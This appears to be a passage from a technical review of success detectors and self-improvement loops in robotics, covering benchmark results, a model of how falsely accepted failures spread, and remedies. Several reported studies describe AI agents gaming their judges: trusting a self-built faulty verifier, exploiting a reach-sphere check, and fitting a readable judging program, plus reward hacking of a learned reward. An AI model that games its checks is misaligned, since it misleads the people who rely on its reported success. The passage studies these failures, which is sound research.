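Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared its detector with. Du and colleagues compared theirs with small single-task classifiers and with an untuned Flamingo that was guessing. Fine-tuning raised Flamingo's accuracy from 50% to 83% on familiar household tasks, but almost any training would have been an improvement. The starting models in FailBench were more accurate, so fine-tuning could more easily make them worse.

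General models have also improved a good deal since 2023. FailBench allows a rough comparison because it tests every model on the same attempts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.555, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a later model of about the same size, scored 0.675. GPT-4o scored 0.69, and the more recent Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77.

*TOPReward* (2026) describes a way to get better success judgments from an untuned model. It asks the model whether the task succeeded, reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written answer, and combines scores from several prompts, including scores for the opening parts of the video. On 279 attempts recorded with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, Qwen3-VL-32B reached an AUROC of 0.965 this way and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.939. Robometer-4B, the progress-scoring model from Liang and colleagues, has a trained part for judging success and reached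 0.930. These figures measure how well the scores rank episodes, not how accurate the verdicts are at a fixed threshold.

A detector's score can also change greatly between test sets, even when the robots are similar, so its score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. The same Robometer-4B had an AUROC of 0.777 on Chen's SO-101 episodes.

Detector performance differs most between familiar and unfamiliar settings. Chen compared one detector with one baseline in both, and the detector beat the baseline by 7.1 points on the SO-101 arm but trailed it by 1.2 points on the other robots. Guardian shows the same pattern across FailBench's sources. Fine-tuning on a narrow collection can teach a model about that collection's cameras, its mix of successes and failures, and the method used to create its artificial failures, none of which helps elsewhere.

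Two specialist detectors, RoboFAC and ViFailback, labeled almost every attempt a failure. Of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, both misjudged 82%. Most attempts in their published test sets are failures, and if their training data had a similar mix, training would have favored answering "failure". This explanation is a guess, because the benchmark scores alone cannot show what caused the bias.

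Fine-tuning can also make a model lose general knowledge, which the penalty in Chen's recipe aims to prevent. On unfamiliar robots, the starting model had an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.890 after fine-tuning with the penalty and 0.847 without it. These results are consistent with the penalty helping, but the evidence is weak because each version had only one training run.

### The strongest models of autumn 2026

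The best score among the 13 detectors FailBench tested was 0.77. Other models may do better, because FailBench left out the strongest ones available when it appeared, such as GPT-6 Astra. Chen tested Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These models received four frames from the main camera, while the fine-tuned detector received ten frames plus the final view from any other camera.

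| Model | Frames from the main camera | SO-101: AUROC | SO-101: balanced accuracy | Unfamiliar robots: AUROC | Unfamiliar robots: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's detector | 10 | 0.993 | 95.2% | 0.890 | 78.2% |
| Its starting model | 10 | 0.979 | 88.1% | 0.900 | 79.4% |
| Its starting model | 4 | 0.983 | 87.7% | 0.880 | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.862 | 77.8% |
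| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0.989 | 92.8% | 0.865 | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.978 | 91.9% | 0.861 | 73.9% |

On the SO-101 arm, Astra came within 1.9 points of the fine-tuned detector, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Astra used fewer frames and had no robot-specific training from Chen. On the two withheld tasks, Astra judged 77 of 80 episodes correctly, while the fine-tuned detector judged 74 correctly. No model in the table reached 80% on unfamiliar robots.

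The API models might do better with more frames. The starting model's AUROC on unfamiliar robots was 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, but the prompt wording also changed. Astra and Sol also supplied many of the detector's training labels, so its score partly reflects what it learned from them.

Newer models have probably improved on older ones, but results from ArmnetBench, a collection of SO-101 recordings, don't show by how much. The older Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on the 300 attempts that FailBench drew from the collection, while the newer Astra scored 93.3% on the 268 that Chen drew. FailBench's sample may be harder. It includes only attempts by the most successful of the collection's seven policies, and Guan and colleagues found in simulation that a better policy can leave failures that are harder to judge. It also includes 98 attempts that involve two arms. Chen's starting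 model scored 88% on Chen's sample, which also suggests that this sample is easier.

Detectors do well when a person could tell from the video whether the robot succeeded. Chen tested them on 135 community recordings with clear outcomes, from contributors whose videos were not in the fine-tuned detector's training set. Astra judged 125 correctly, the fine-tuned detector 126 and Opus 127. These scores exclude the 65 ambiguous recordings.

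### What detectors misjudge

In FailBench, detectors' performance depended more on the type of evidence needed than on the type of robot. Navasardyan and colleagues found that one detector could do well on one data source and badly on another that used the same class of arm. Detectors were good at detecting failures that could be seen from which object moved, such as picking up the wrong item or one of the wrong colour. They were poor at detecting failures that involve physical contact, such as the gripper closing on nothing or a grasp slipping.

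Assembly was the hardest source. Its 124 short recordings show a person steering a robot arm to fit parts on a standard test board or remove them, filmed by two fixed cameras and one on the arm's wrist. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52, and none scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, though Gemma reached 0.61 in the later run. With 124 recordings, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about nine points, so even the best detector was only just distinguishable from guessing. FailBench suggests that the task may require knowledge of the particular board, or that the parts are too small and the movements too fine.

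When an image covers the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated. Cropping the image to the relevant area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points but did not solve the problem. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact directly, but none of the detectors received those signals.

Detectors also have to give a verdict when the images are unclear. In one FailBench attempt, a UR5 arm was supposed to put food in a box, but its gripper never closed on a bunch of black grapes. From one camera the grapes appear to be inside the gripper, but the other two cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views but did not reconcile them. It wrote that the grapes were inside the gripper and judged the attempt a success.

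In many of the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues read, Gemma named the detail it was unsure about and then answered "success" anyway, as if failure were the outcome that needed proof. Its reasoning was longer on average when it was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). This does not show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since harder episodes may simply lead to longer reasoning.

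This account of the errors is based on the written reasoning of one model. The researchers read a small share of its mistakes without a fixed procedure, and they say that their observations have no statistical support. They also assume, without checking, that the other detectors fail in the same way. The RoboFail source, which contains only failures, provides a little independent evidence. Gemini detected 12 of the 30 failures in the main comparison and 17 in the later run, while RoboReward detected none.

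Other detectors err toward rejection. RoboFAC rejects nearly everything, Luo's detector rejected almost every success on the unfamiliar arm, and Chen's gave probabilities that were too low on new robots. All three had been fine-tuned. Until a team has labelled some episodes from a new robot, it therefore cannot assume that a fine-tuned detector's mistakes there will be mostly false acceptances or mostly false rejections.

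## What happens when a robot trains on failures its detector accepted?

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can repeat a failure in the next round if the detector accepted it. Over several rounds, such errors can die out or spread. Simple arithmetic shows that the outcome depends more on which failures the detector accepts than on how many.

### A loop that copies whatever the detector accepts

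Suppose the next policy exactly copies the mix of episodes it trains on. If 63% of the accepted episodes are real successes, the next policy succeeds 63% of the time. Its success rate then equals the detector's precision in the previous round, and the rule for precision gives the change from one round to the next. With *s* as the true success rate, *r* as the recall and *f* as the false positive rate,

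$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{r}{f}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of success by *r*/*f*, where *r* is the share of successes the detector accepts and *f* is the share of failures it accepts. A detector that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures triples the odds each round. A policy that starts with a 30% success rate would reach 56%, 79%, 92% and 97% over four rounds.

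Even a poor detector can improve the policy in this copying model. A detector that accepts 50% of successes and 40% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing, yet it multiplies the policy's odds of success by 1.25 each round and raises its success rate from 30% to 51% in four rounds. If the detector accepts successes and failures at the same rate, the policy doesn't change, and if it accepts failures at a higher rate, the policy gets worse.

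The result rests on six assumptions:

- The policy reproduces the mix of outcomes in its training data. It learns nothing more general from them and adds no mistakes of its own.
- Each round trains only on the episodes accepted in the round before, without human demonstrations or older data.
- The detector's *r* and *f* stay the same in every round.
- All failures are alike, so the detector is equally likely to accept any of them.
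- The tasks and starting positions do not change, and no new kind of success or failure appears.
- There are always enough accepted episodes to train on, and chance plays no part.

All of the model's assumptions are false to some degree. The last one, for example, means that the model ignores wasted data. The detector that Luo trained on BridgeData V2 rejected nearly every success on a different arm, but its *r*/*f* of 3 is as good as that of CogVLM, the judge in SOAR.

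SOAR provides a loose check on the copying model's prediction for the first round. With the error rates from SOAR's audit, the model predicts that the success rate will rise from 28% to 54%, and the real robots reached 57%. The agreement is partly luck, because those error rates cannot hold for the whole dataset and the policies also trained on the original data. One round also can't show whether errors build up over later rounds.

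### When some failures look like successes

The most important assumption is that the detector is equally likely to accept any failure. A detector easily rejects an episode in which the carrot never leaves the table, but it may accept nearly every episode in which the carrot ends up on the rim of the plate. An average false positive rate hides this difference, even though filtering in every round removes the first kind of failure and may keep nearly all of the second.

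In an example with invented numbers, a policy succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and the detector accepts 90% of those successes. Another 60% of attempts are visible failures, of which the detector accepts 10%. The last 10% are near misses, and the detector accepts all of them.

Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 430: 270 successes, 60 visible failures and 100 near misses. Successes make up 63% of the accepted attempts, so the next policy succeeds 63% of the time. Near misses make up 23%, more than twice their share before filtering. Repeating the filtering and training gives the table below, where each row describes the attempts by one round's policy.

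| Round | Real successes | Visible failures | Near misses | Share the detector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| 1 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 81% |
| 2 | 70% | 2% | 29% | 91% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.2% | 31% | 93% |
| 4 | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% | 93% |

The loop works well at first because it removes the visible failures, which were most of the problem. By round 2 these are almost gone, and filtering no longer helps. The detector still discards one success in ten and no near misses, so near misses slowly replace successes in the training data. The detector's acceptance rate, the only success rate a team without human checks would have, keeps rising after the true success rate has peaked. By round 4 it overstates the true rate by 27 percentage points, up from 13 at the start.

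Filtering selects whatever the detector accepts. The general rule is that after *n* rounds, the share of each kind of episode is proportional to its starting share *p* times its acceptance rate *a* raised to the power *n*:

$$p_i(n) = \frac{p_i\,a_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j^{\,n}}$$

In the long run, only the kind of attempt with the highest acceptance rate remains, which here is the near miss. Near misses outnumber successes from round 11 onward. From round 19, the policy does worse than it did before it started practising, while the detector accepts 97% of its attempts.

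Small changes in the detector's acceptance rates change the outcome. If it accepted 80% of near misses, the true success rate would reach 83% by round 4 and keep rising, because the detector would then accept successes more often than near misses. If it accepted every success and every near miss, the two would stay in their starting ratio of three to one, and the true success rate would level off at 75%. So near misses only slow improvement if the detector accepts them less often than successes, limit it if the detector accepts both equally often, and lower the true success rate only if the detector accepts them more often.

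An audit of round 0 would not reveal the problem. It would show that the detector accepts 90% of successes and 160 of 700 failures, or 23%. If there were only one kind of failure, those rates would predict success rates of 63%, 87%, 96% and 99% in successive rounds. The first prediction is correct, but the later ones are far too high because the false positive rate among the remaining failures climbs to 66% in round 1 and 95% in round 2, even though the detector has not changed.

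### Do real detectors treat failures this unevenly?

Guan and colleagues' simulated tray task is closest to the invented case, because their frozen VLM accepted nearly every cube held just below the tray's rim and none held above it.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) compares two simulated tasks, in which a pair of arms either passed a cube from one gripper to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Small random shifts in the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that a crude check based on the arms' own readings had marked as successes. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 insertions had really failed, and Bedi trained detectors to find them.

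A detector that used only the speeds of the arm joints caught 97% of the failed transfers but only 65% of the failed insertions. A detector that used the final camera image caught 99% of the failed transfers and 94% of the failed insertions. In the copying model, the joint-speed detector has an *r*/*f* of about 35 on transfers and 2.3 on insertions. Bedi warns that these figures are optimistic, because the simulator has no sensor noise and the differences in joint speed were about one part in a thousand. The image detector's task was also easy, since it located the object by its colour. The study used one random seed and a scripted controller, so it supports the claim that the failures a detector misses depend on the task, but it doesn't establish any particular rate.

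### Filtered and unfiltered practice

Under the copying model, perfect filtering should give a perfect policy after one round, because every accepted episode is a success, and training without a filter should change nothing. Experiments with SILVR, a system for robots that plan by generating video, contradict the first prediction and partly contradict the second.

SILVR has a video model that generates the next few frames of a task from the current camera picture and an instruction. A second model predicts the arm movements that would turn one frame into the next, and the robot carries them out. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, trained both models on demonstrations of 8 tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark, and then had the system practise 12 tasks it had never seen. In each round, it attempted each task 30 times and fine-tuned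 the models on the attempts judged successful in that round and earlier ones.

| Filter | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own success check | 14.7% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| A frozen VLM | 17.0% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |

Perfect filtering nearly doubled success in the first round and tripled it over four rounds, but it didn't produce a perfect policy. The copying model badly overstates how fast the policy improves, because a handful of successes doesn't teach a policy to succeed every time. CoachSI's plain self-practice, which also filtered with the simulator's check, gained under five points.

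Filtering by the VLM also worked, though less well than the simulator's check. It started 2.3 points ahead and finished 5.8 points behind. The variation between three training seeds was as large as 4.5 points for a single entry, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap could come from false rejections as easily as from false acceptances. Luo and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Both led to improvement over the rounds, and Gemini did better. Without any filter, the gains in MetaWorld were marginal, close to the flat line that the copying model predicts.

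By contrast, training a real Franka Panda arm on all its attempts, including failures, raised its success in every round. The robot had to push a cup of a named colour or open a drawer of a new colour. The orange and purple cups were absent from the 120 demonstrations. A person judged every attempt, so the experiment compared human filtering with no filtering.

Luo and colleagues credit the way SILVR generates videos on the real arm, which combines a small video model trained on the robot's own attempts with a large one that learned from internet video and stays fixed. They argue that the small model can still learn from a failed attempt what the scene looks like, which motions are possible and how objects respond, while the large model supplies the idea of the task. Without the large model, performance on the real arm stalled or fell from round to round. These trends are suggestive at best,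 because each round had only 30 or 36 attempts, which gives a success rate near 50% a margin of error of about 17 points.

SILVR's result means that a false acceptance can do less harm than the copying model predicts, depending on what the robot learns from the episode. A policy that learns to repeat the recorded actions when told to push the orange cup copies the failure, but a model that learns how the arm and cups move can still make use of the episode. SOAR's hindsight relabelling limits the harm in a similar way.

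A team also cannot tell from a flat success curve alone whether bad verdicts from the detector stopped its robot improving. When Luo and colleagues ran the simulated loop for ten rounds, the gains almost stopped after the fifth. They suspect that the system settled on one way of doing each task and kept collecting similar episodes. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a loop that retrains on the attempts that reached the goal, and its success rate also levelled off after an initial rise.

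### A verifier calibrated on sixteen episodes

The most extreme case of false acceptance comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system with no fine-tuned detector. In SEAR, a language model agent improves a robot by writing control code, running it and saving useful routines and notes in a library for later tasks. The researchers tested these agents on 330 simulated tasks. In one setting, called self-exploration, the agent gets no instructions and no judge, so it invents its own practice tasks and must build its own way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

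In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program in its first session to check whether an object had been placed correctly. It calibrated the program on 16 episodes, only three of which were failures, and nothing had moved in any of those three. A check that only detected movement would have passed this test perfectly. Even if the three failures had been typical, rejecting all of them would have been consistent with a false positive rate as high as 63%.

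The program later reported success on 699 attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent also stopped when the program reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. It then recorded the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. On the real tasks, the agent succeeded at 4.6%. Two other runs with the same setup but without that program scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

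The comparison does not prove that the verifier caused the whole gap, because runs with the same setup often had very different results. Two runs with another model differed by 20.9 points. The 637 shortened attempts directly show how the error reduced the robot's practice. Because the agent changed only code and notes, no policy retrained on the accepted episodes. The case therefore confirms that a wrong verdict can persist and spread, but it does not show how fast failures multiply in training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the persistence to the lack of any step that rechecks a saved lesson.

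Their tests on physical robots also show that practice results can overstate what a robot can do even when every verdict is correct. An agent practised each task until it had succeeded ten times in a row or had used 12 hours. Six runs reached ten in a row, but only one of them then succeeded in all ten test scenes that a person had set up, and two succeeded in only four each. The agent had chosen its own starting positions in practice when it reset the table, and it rarely chose hard ones. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice starts required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

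### 57 accepted changes and no success

Wang (2026) ran a loop for 123 rounds over several weeks in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, far longer than the others. OpenAI models wrote and revised the code for a simulated kitchen robot, and also found and installed other models for it to use. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The loop accepted 57 changes to the robot's skills, but the robot failed all 486 of its attempts at the fridge task.

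The judge in this loop read the simulator's state, so it had information that no camera-based detector has. Unlike those detectors, it judged whether a change to the code was an improvement. A change first had to fix a recorded failure in a simulator replay. The new code then had to do at least as well as the old code, and usually better, in new scenes and on a task that the agent never saw.

This acceptance test was sometimes too strict. It required a change to fix 60% of the recorded failures of the kind it targeted, but most kinds had only one or two recordings, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected automatically. The test rejected 119 changes that had fixed at least one recorded failure. In other cases it was too lenient. When the old code already did as well as possible in the new scenes, the required improvement was zero, and a change could pass by fixing only the recordings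 that the agent had studied while writing it. Twenty-two changes passed between rounds 40 and 65 even though they did no better or worse than the code they replaced in any comparison.

The comparisons were also noisy. The system reran the old and new code in 36 cases where their outcomes had differed. The difference held up in 19 cases and vanished in 16, and one case was not measured. A single comparison in a new scene was therefore only slightly better evidence than a coin toss. In the copying model, such a test accepts useful and useless changes at nearly the same rate, so repetition achieves little.

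One of the judge's errors resembled the invented detector's blind spot. For much of the run, the judge counted a position as within reach if it lay inside a sphere of radius 0.85 metres around the base of the arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the target lay almost exactly on the sphere's surface. Wang counted 276 recorded "successes" at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, and the grasps that followed failed because the arm could not reach the target. The loop had selected for the judge's definition of success where it differed from real success, even though the judge had perfect knowledge of the scene. A related problem affected the easier task of putting an object in the sink, which succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts. In 9 of those 14 successes an earlier step had failed, and the object often dropped into the sink by chance, so a loop that learned from these episodes would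 reinforce accidental successes.

Better tests might not have made the fridge task succeed, which takes about fifteen steps. More than half of the attempts in the later rounds failed at the first step, and under 1% got through five, so improving a late step could rarely affect the outcome. In round 118, for example, the test accepted a better way of grasping, whose advantage had held up in a repeated comparison, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded. The study is also a single run in one kitchen, during which Wang changed the underlying models twice and repaired the test. He presents it as a way to identify mechanisms, not to measure their effects.

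### Improvement that disappears under another judge

If a self-improvement loop selects for what its judge accepts, some of the measured gain should disappear when a different judge scores the same episodes. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* GPT-6 Astra wrote code to control a robot, and over five rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 revised Astra's library of skills and notes after each batch of attempts. In one version of the experiment, Claude could read the program that judged success, while in the other it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

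Huang and colleagues examined 16 tasks in which the judging program did not match the instruction. One program, for instance, required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of presses on a red one, a requirement missing from the instruction. Judged by the original programs, the version that could read them succeeded in 51.6% of 320 test episodes, against 27.8% for the version that could not. When the researchers rewrote the programs to check only what the instructions specified and judged the same episodes again, the scores were 45.0% and 47.2%.

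Most of the original programs were too strict, whereas a detector that passes near misses is too lenient, and no robot policy was retrained here. The rewritten programs also reflect the researchers' own reading of the instructions. The measurement problem still applies, because a 24-point lead depended on which judge was used even though the system's true behaviour was the same in both comparisons. In reinforcement learning, where the policy is trained to get high scores, *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training a simulated robot on Robometer's learned reward raised both its successes and its rate of acting on the wrong object, while training on the true reward raised only its successes.

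### The missing experiment

A direct test of the copying model would corrupt the verdicts of one real robot's detector by known amounts and retrain the policy for several rounds at each level of error. No published study appears to have done this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, lists the judge's error rate among the figures that reports of improvement rarely state, so past experiments cannot easily substitute for this test.

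Two studies each contain part of the experiment. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) varied detector error but did not retrain the policy. It tested systems in which a VLM gives a robot policy one command at a time and moves on when a success detector reports that the command is complete. The researchers corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's verdicts. Performance did not drop at 10%. At higher rates, false acceptances reduced it severely, probably because the VLM moved on before the robot had finished the last command, while false rejections reduced it moderately. The researchers corrupted each check independently, so a false rejection was usually corrected moments later, whereas a real detector that misjudges a scene is likely to misjudge it again a second later.

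In one experiment, *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) retrained a real robot on demonstrations, some of which had the wrong instruction. The policy trained on all the data succeeded 73.8% of the time. Removing the demonstrations flagged by one automatic method raised this to 78.8%, and removing those flagged by another lowered it to 67.5%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, so differences of five points may be noise. The results still suggest that filtering can be worse than not filtering when data is scarce, because it also removes good examples. Keeping the flagged demonstrations and correcting their instructions worked better with both methods, at 90.0% and 85.0%. A wrong instruction is easier to repair than an accepted failure, which may have no correct instruction that anyone would want the robot to learn.

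### What slows the build-up

Published loops differ from the copying model in ways that mostly protect them. The biggest difference is that they keep training on human data. SOAR mixed accepted episodes with its original training set, RoboCat retrained on its demonstrations as well as its own attempts, and SILVR did the same on the Panda arm. Human demonstrations are nearly all real successes, so they raise the share of successes in each round's training data.

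In the invented case, suppose demonstrations make up 20% of each training set. True success then goes from 30% to 70%, 81%, 84% and 86% over successive rounds, and the near misses gradually disappear. The detector accepts near misses 1.11 times as often as successes, so demonstrations must dilute near misses by at least that factor in each round to stop them growing, which requires a share of at least 10%. With a share of 5%, true success still rises above 70% in the early rounds but eventually falls to 50%.

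A fixed number of demonstrations gives less protection against accepted failures as the robot adds its own episodes, unless the team gives the demonstrations extra weight. If a team starts with 50 demonstrations and adds 500 accepted episodes per round, the demonstrations make up 9% of the data after one round and 2% after four.

Keeping the accepted episodes from earlier rounds, as SILVR does, also slows the drift. In the invented case, the true success rates are 30%, 63%, 67%, 68% and 68%, with no fall by round 4. But the near misses accepted in earlier rounds also stay in the data, so the true success rate levels off well below the detector's figure of about 90%.

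Exploration weakens the effect by adding variety. In the copying model, a kind of behaviour that disappears never comes back, so filtering can only narrow what the policy does. A robot that tries new approaches, or has a coach suggest them as in CoachSI, can discover successes that the filter then reinforces. But exploration can also turn up new near misses, which the filter would reinforce too.

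New failures can also help by giving the filter more to remove. By round 2 of the copying model, the filter has run out of failures it can detect, but real robots keep producing them as objects, lighting and gripper wear change, and as the policy starts to fail differently. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) found that a policy's failures changed over two rounds of practice in simulation. Its system uses small programs to look for particular ways of failing, and programs revised for the second round explained more of the new policy's failures. Success rose in both rounds, from 79% to 93% in total on one benchmark and from 79% to 91% on another, with the larger gain in the first round. Filtering still removes some failures as long as the detector can recognise most new ones, but the older near misses remain in the data.

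Finally, the copying model assumes that the policy faithfully reproduces near misses, but some near misses are random errors. If a robot aims at the centre of the plate and sometimes lands on the left rim and sometimes on the right, a policy trained on all these episodes may learn to aim at the centre, and the near misses would not multiply. A consistent error, such as always opening the gripper too late, would not average out, so it would spread. Guan and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether their hovers were random or consistent errors, because the accepted hovers never went into the training data.

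## Which design choices limit the damage from wrong verdicts?

A false acceptance, in which the detector accepts a failed episode, harms a robot only if the policy then learns from that episode. A team can make the detector less likely to accept failures, or it can train the policy to rely less on the verdict. Every remedy has a drawback, usually the loss of good episodes, more computing time or more human work.

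### Stricter acceptance

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg, with a frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. On clips from demonstrations, the VLM accepted 5.3% of those where the nut was not yet on the peg and 0.6% of those where it was. It therefore accepted failures at about nine times the rate of successes. In the copying model, a detector with that ratio makes the policy worse, even with a false positive rate as low as 5.3%.

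Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM's weights alone and rewrites its instruction. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which every frame has a label for whether the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one frame later each time, so 100 frames give 100 clips. The VLM judges the clips with the current instruction. A second VLM then receives the error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it raises the score

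$$O = \mathrm{TNR} + 0.01 \times \mathrm{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects, and TPR is its recall on finished ones. In the search's score, one percentage point of TNR counts as much as the entire recall. An instruction that makes the detector reject every clip scores 1.00 and a perfect one scores 1.01, so the search easily gets stuck on rejecting everything. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran it ten times per task and kept the best result. Each run makes 100 proposals and takes 1.5 to 4 hours.

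| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

In the can task, the VLM often accepted an attempt as soon as the arm picked up the can, so the new instruction requires the can to sit stably in a compartment and the gripper to have let go and stopped moving. In the square-nut task, the search removed the last 1.4% of false acceptances, but recall fell by four fifths.

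The zeros in the table are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a working robot, because they were measured on the same clips the method used for its search. Those clips came from three successful demonstrations per task, so an "unfinished" clip shows a task on its way to success, and no clip shows a can slipping out of the gripper. Some of the new instructions also contain odd criteria. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, and an alternative for closing a box requires the box to be off the table, which is not part of the task. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

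The policy results are better evidence because only the instruction changed, not the learning method or the VLM. Policies did better with the rewritten instruction on four tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark (ten training runs each) and two from another simulator (five runs each). Success rates in MetaWorld rose by up to 40%. Policies trained with RoboReward, a fine-tuned model, almost never succeeded on the same four tasks.

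Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about equal to the rate with a hand-written success check. This was one task with three training runs, and the hand-written check measured the position of the gripper, not the lid.

### Choosing a threshold

If a detector returns a probability, a team can also make it stricter by raising the threshold. Suppose a false acceptance costs *c* times as much as a false rejection. Accepting an episode with success probability *p* then has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*), and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p*. Accepting is cheaper when

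$$p > \frac{c}{c+1}$$

If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting an episode as a success is the usual 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9. These thresholds assume well-calibrated probabilities, but the *RoboJev* detector's probabilities were usually too low on unfamiliar robots. A team should therefore check the threshold on labelled episodes from its own robot.

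Raising the detector's score threshold helps only if failures score lower than successes. Suppose a carrot balanced on the rim of a plate, in full view of the camera, scores 0.95, while a carrot properly on the plate but half hidden by the gripper scores 0.80. A threshold of 0.9 would then accept the failure and reject the success.

A strict threshold also shifts the accepted set toward successes that are easy to see. Suppose half of a robot's successes end in clear view and half end partly hidden, and the detector accepts 95% of the clear ones and 30% of the hidden ones. The clear ones make up 76% of the accepted successes after one round and, in the copying model, 91% after two. Even with 100% precision, the policy would get less practice each round at placements the camera sees badly. Overall recall doesn't reveal this because it combines both kinds of success.

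Filtering also leaves less data for training. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a system that trains a policy on imagined episodes, generated by a video model from the policy's actions. Each episode must pass a check of task progress and a check that the video follows the actions. Of 3,000 episodes per round, 553 passed both checks in the first round and 365 in the second. Discarding imagined episodes wastes only computing time, but a real arm would need almost 17 hours to make 3,000 attempts at SOAR's 20 seconds per attempt.

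### Training that relies less on the verdict

SOAR's policy learns to reach pictures of states the robot actually reached, so the detector's verdict determines which episodes it trains on but not what it learns from each one. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a policy that takes the instruction directly and learns by imitation, training both on the same accepted episodes and testing them on the same six tasks. If the detector accepts a failed attempt at opening a drawer, the imitation policy learns the failed movements as the way to "open the drawer".

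| Training data | Goal-reaching policy | Language policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus accepted episodes from the test scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus accepted episodes from all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to false labels, which they say hurt the language policy but leave the goal-reaching policy mostly unharmed. This explanation is plausible, since 37% of the accepted episodes in their audit were failures, but the table only weakly supports it.

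The fall from 32% to 28% is small. If each task had ten trials, as the rounded rates suggest, the language policy went from 19 to 17 successes in 60 trials. Three tasks got worse, one improved and two stayed the same.

Most of the final gap also existed before either policy trained on a false label. The language policy started at zero because it could not connect the instructions to objects missing from its original data. With episodes from the test scene, it gained 32 points and the goal-reaching policy gained 25. The goal-reaching policy gained more only with data from all ten scenes, when it gained 32 points and the language policy gained 28.

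The training mix also differed between the two conditions. When the policies trained on one scene, the team sampled that scene's episodes at ten times their natural share, which gives the carrot scene about 37% of the training samples. When the policies trained on all ten scenes, the practice data made up 20% of the samples, and the carrot scene's share would have been about 3%. A policy that needed those episodes to learn what "carrot" means could get worse from the dilution alone.

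Another of their comparisons fits the explanation better. Following an earlier method, DIAL, they trained a language policy of the same design on data from the green-block scene, but with instructions that a separate image-and-text model assigned afterwards. It scored 0% on both putting the block in the bowl and taking it out, while the policy trained on SOAR's own instructions scored 50% and 40%. This suggests that language policies are sensitive to bad labels, although a wrong instruction is a different error from a false success. A direct test would remove the false successes by hand and retrain both the language policy and the goal-reaching policy. If false labels caused the harm, the language policy should improve much more.

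The goal-reaching design also has drawbacks. The image-editing model that turns an instruction into a picture stays frozen, so practice cannot teach the robot a new word. The model also sometimes generates a faulty picture, though Zhou and colleagues found that the next one, 20 steps later, usually put the robot back on course. A failure that the detector wrongly accepts still takes up a place in the training data and teaches the robot to reach a state that nobody wanted.

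### Better evidence for the detector

A detector may accept a failure because the decisive detail is too small to see. Navasardyan and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no training. One VLM receives four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and returns a rectangle around the area that should show whether the attempt succeeded. The system crops the fixed-camera views to that rectangle, leaves moving-camera views uncropped, and passes the images to the detector.

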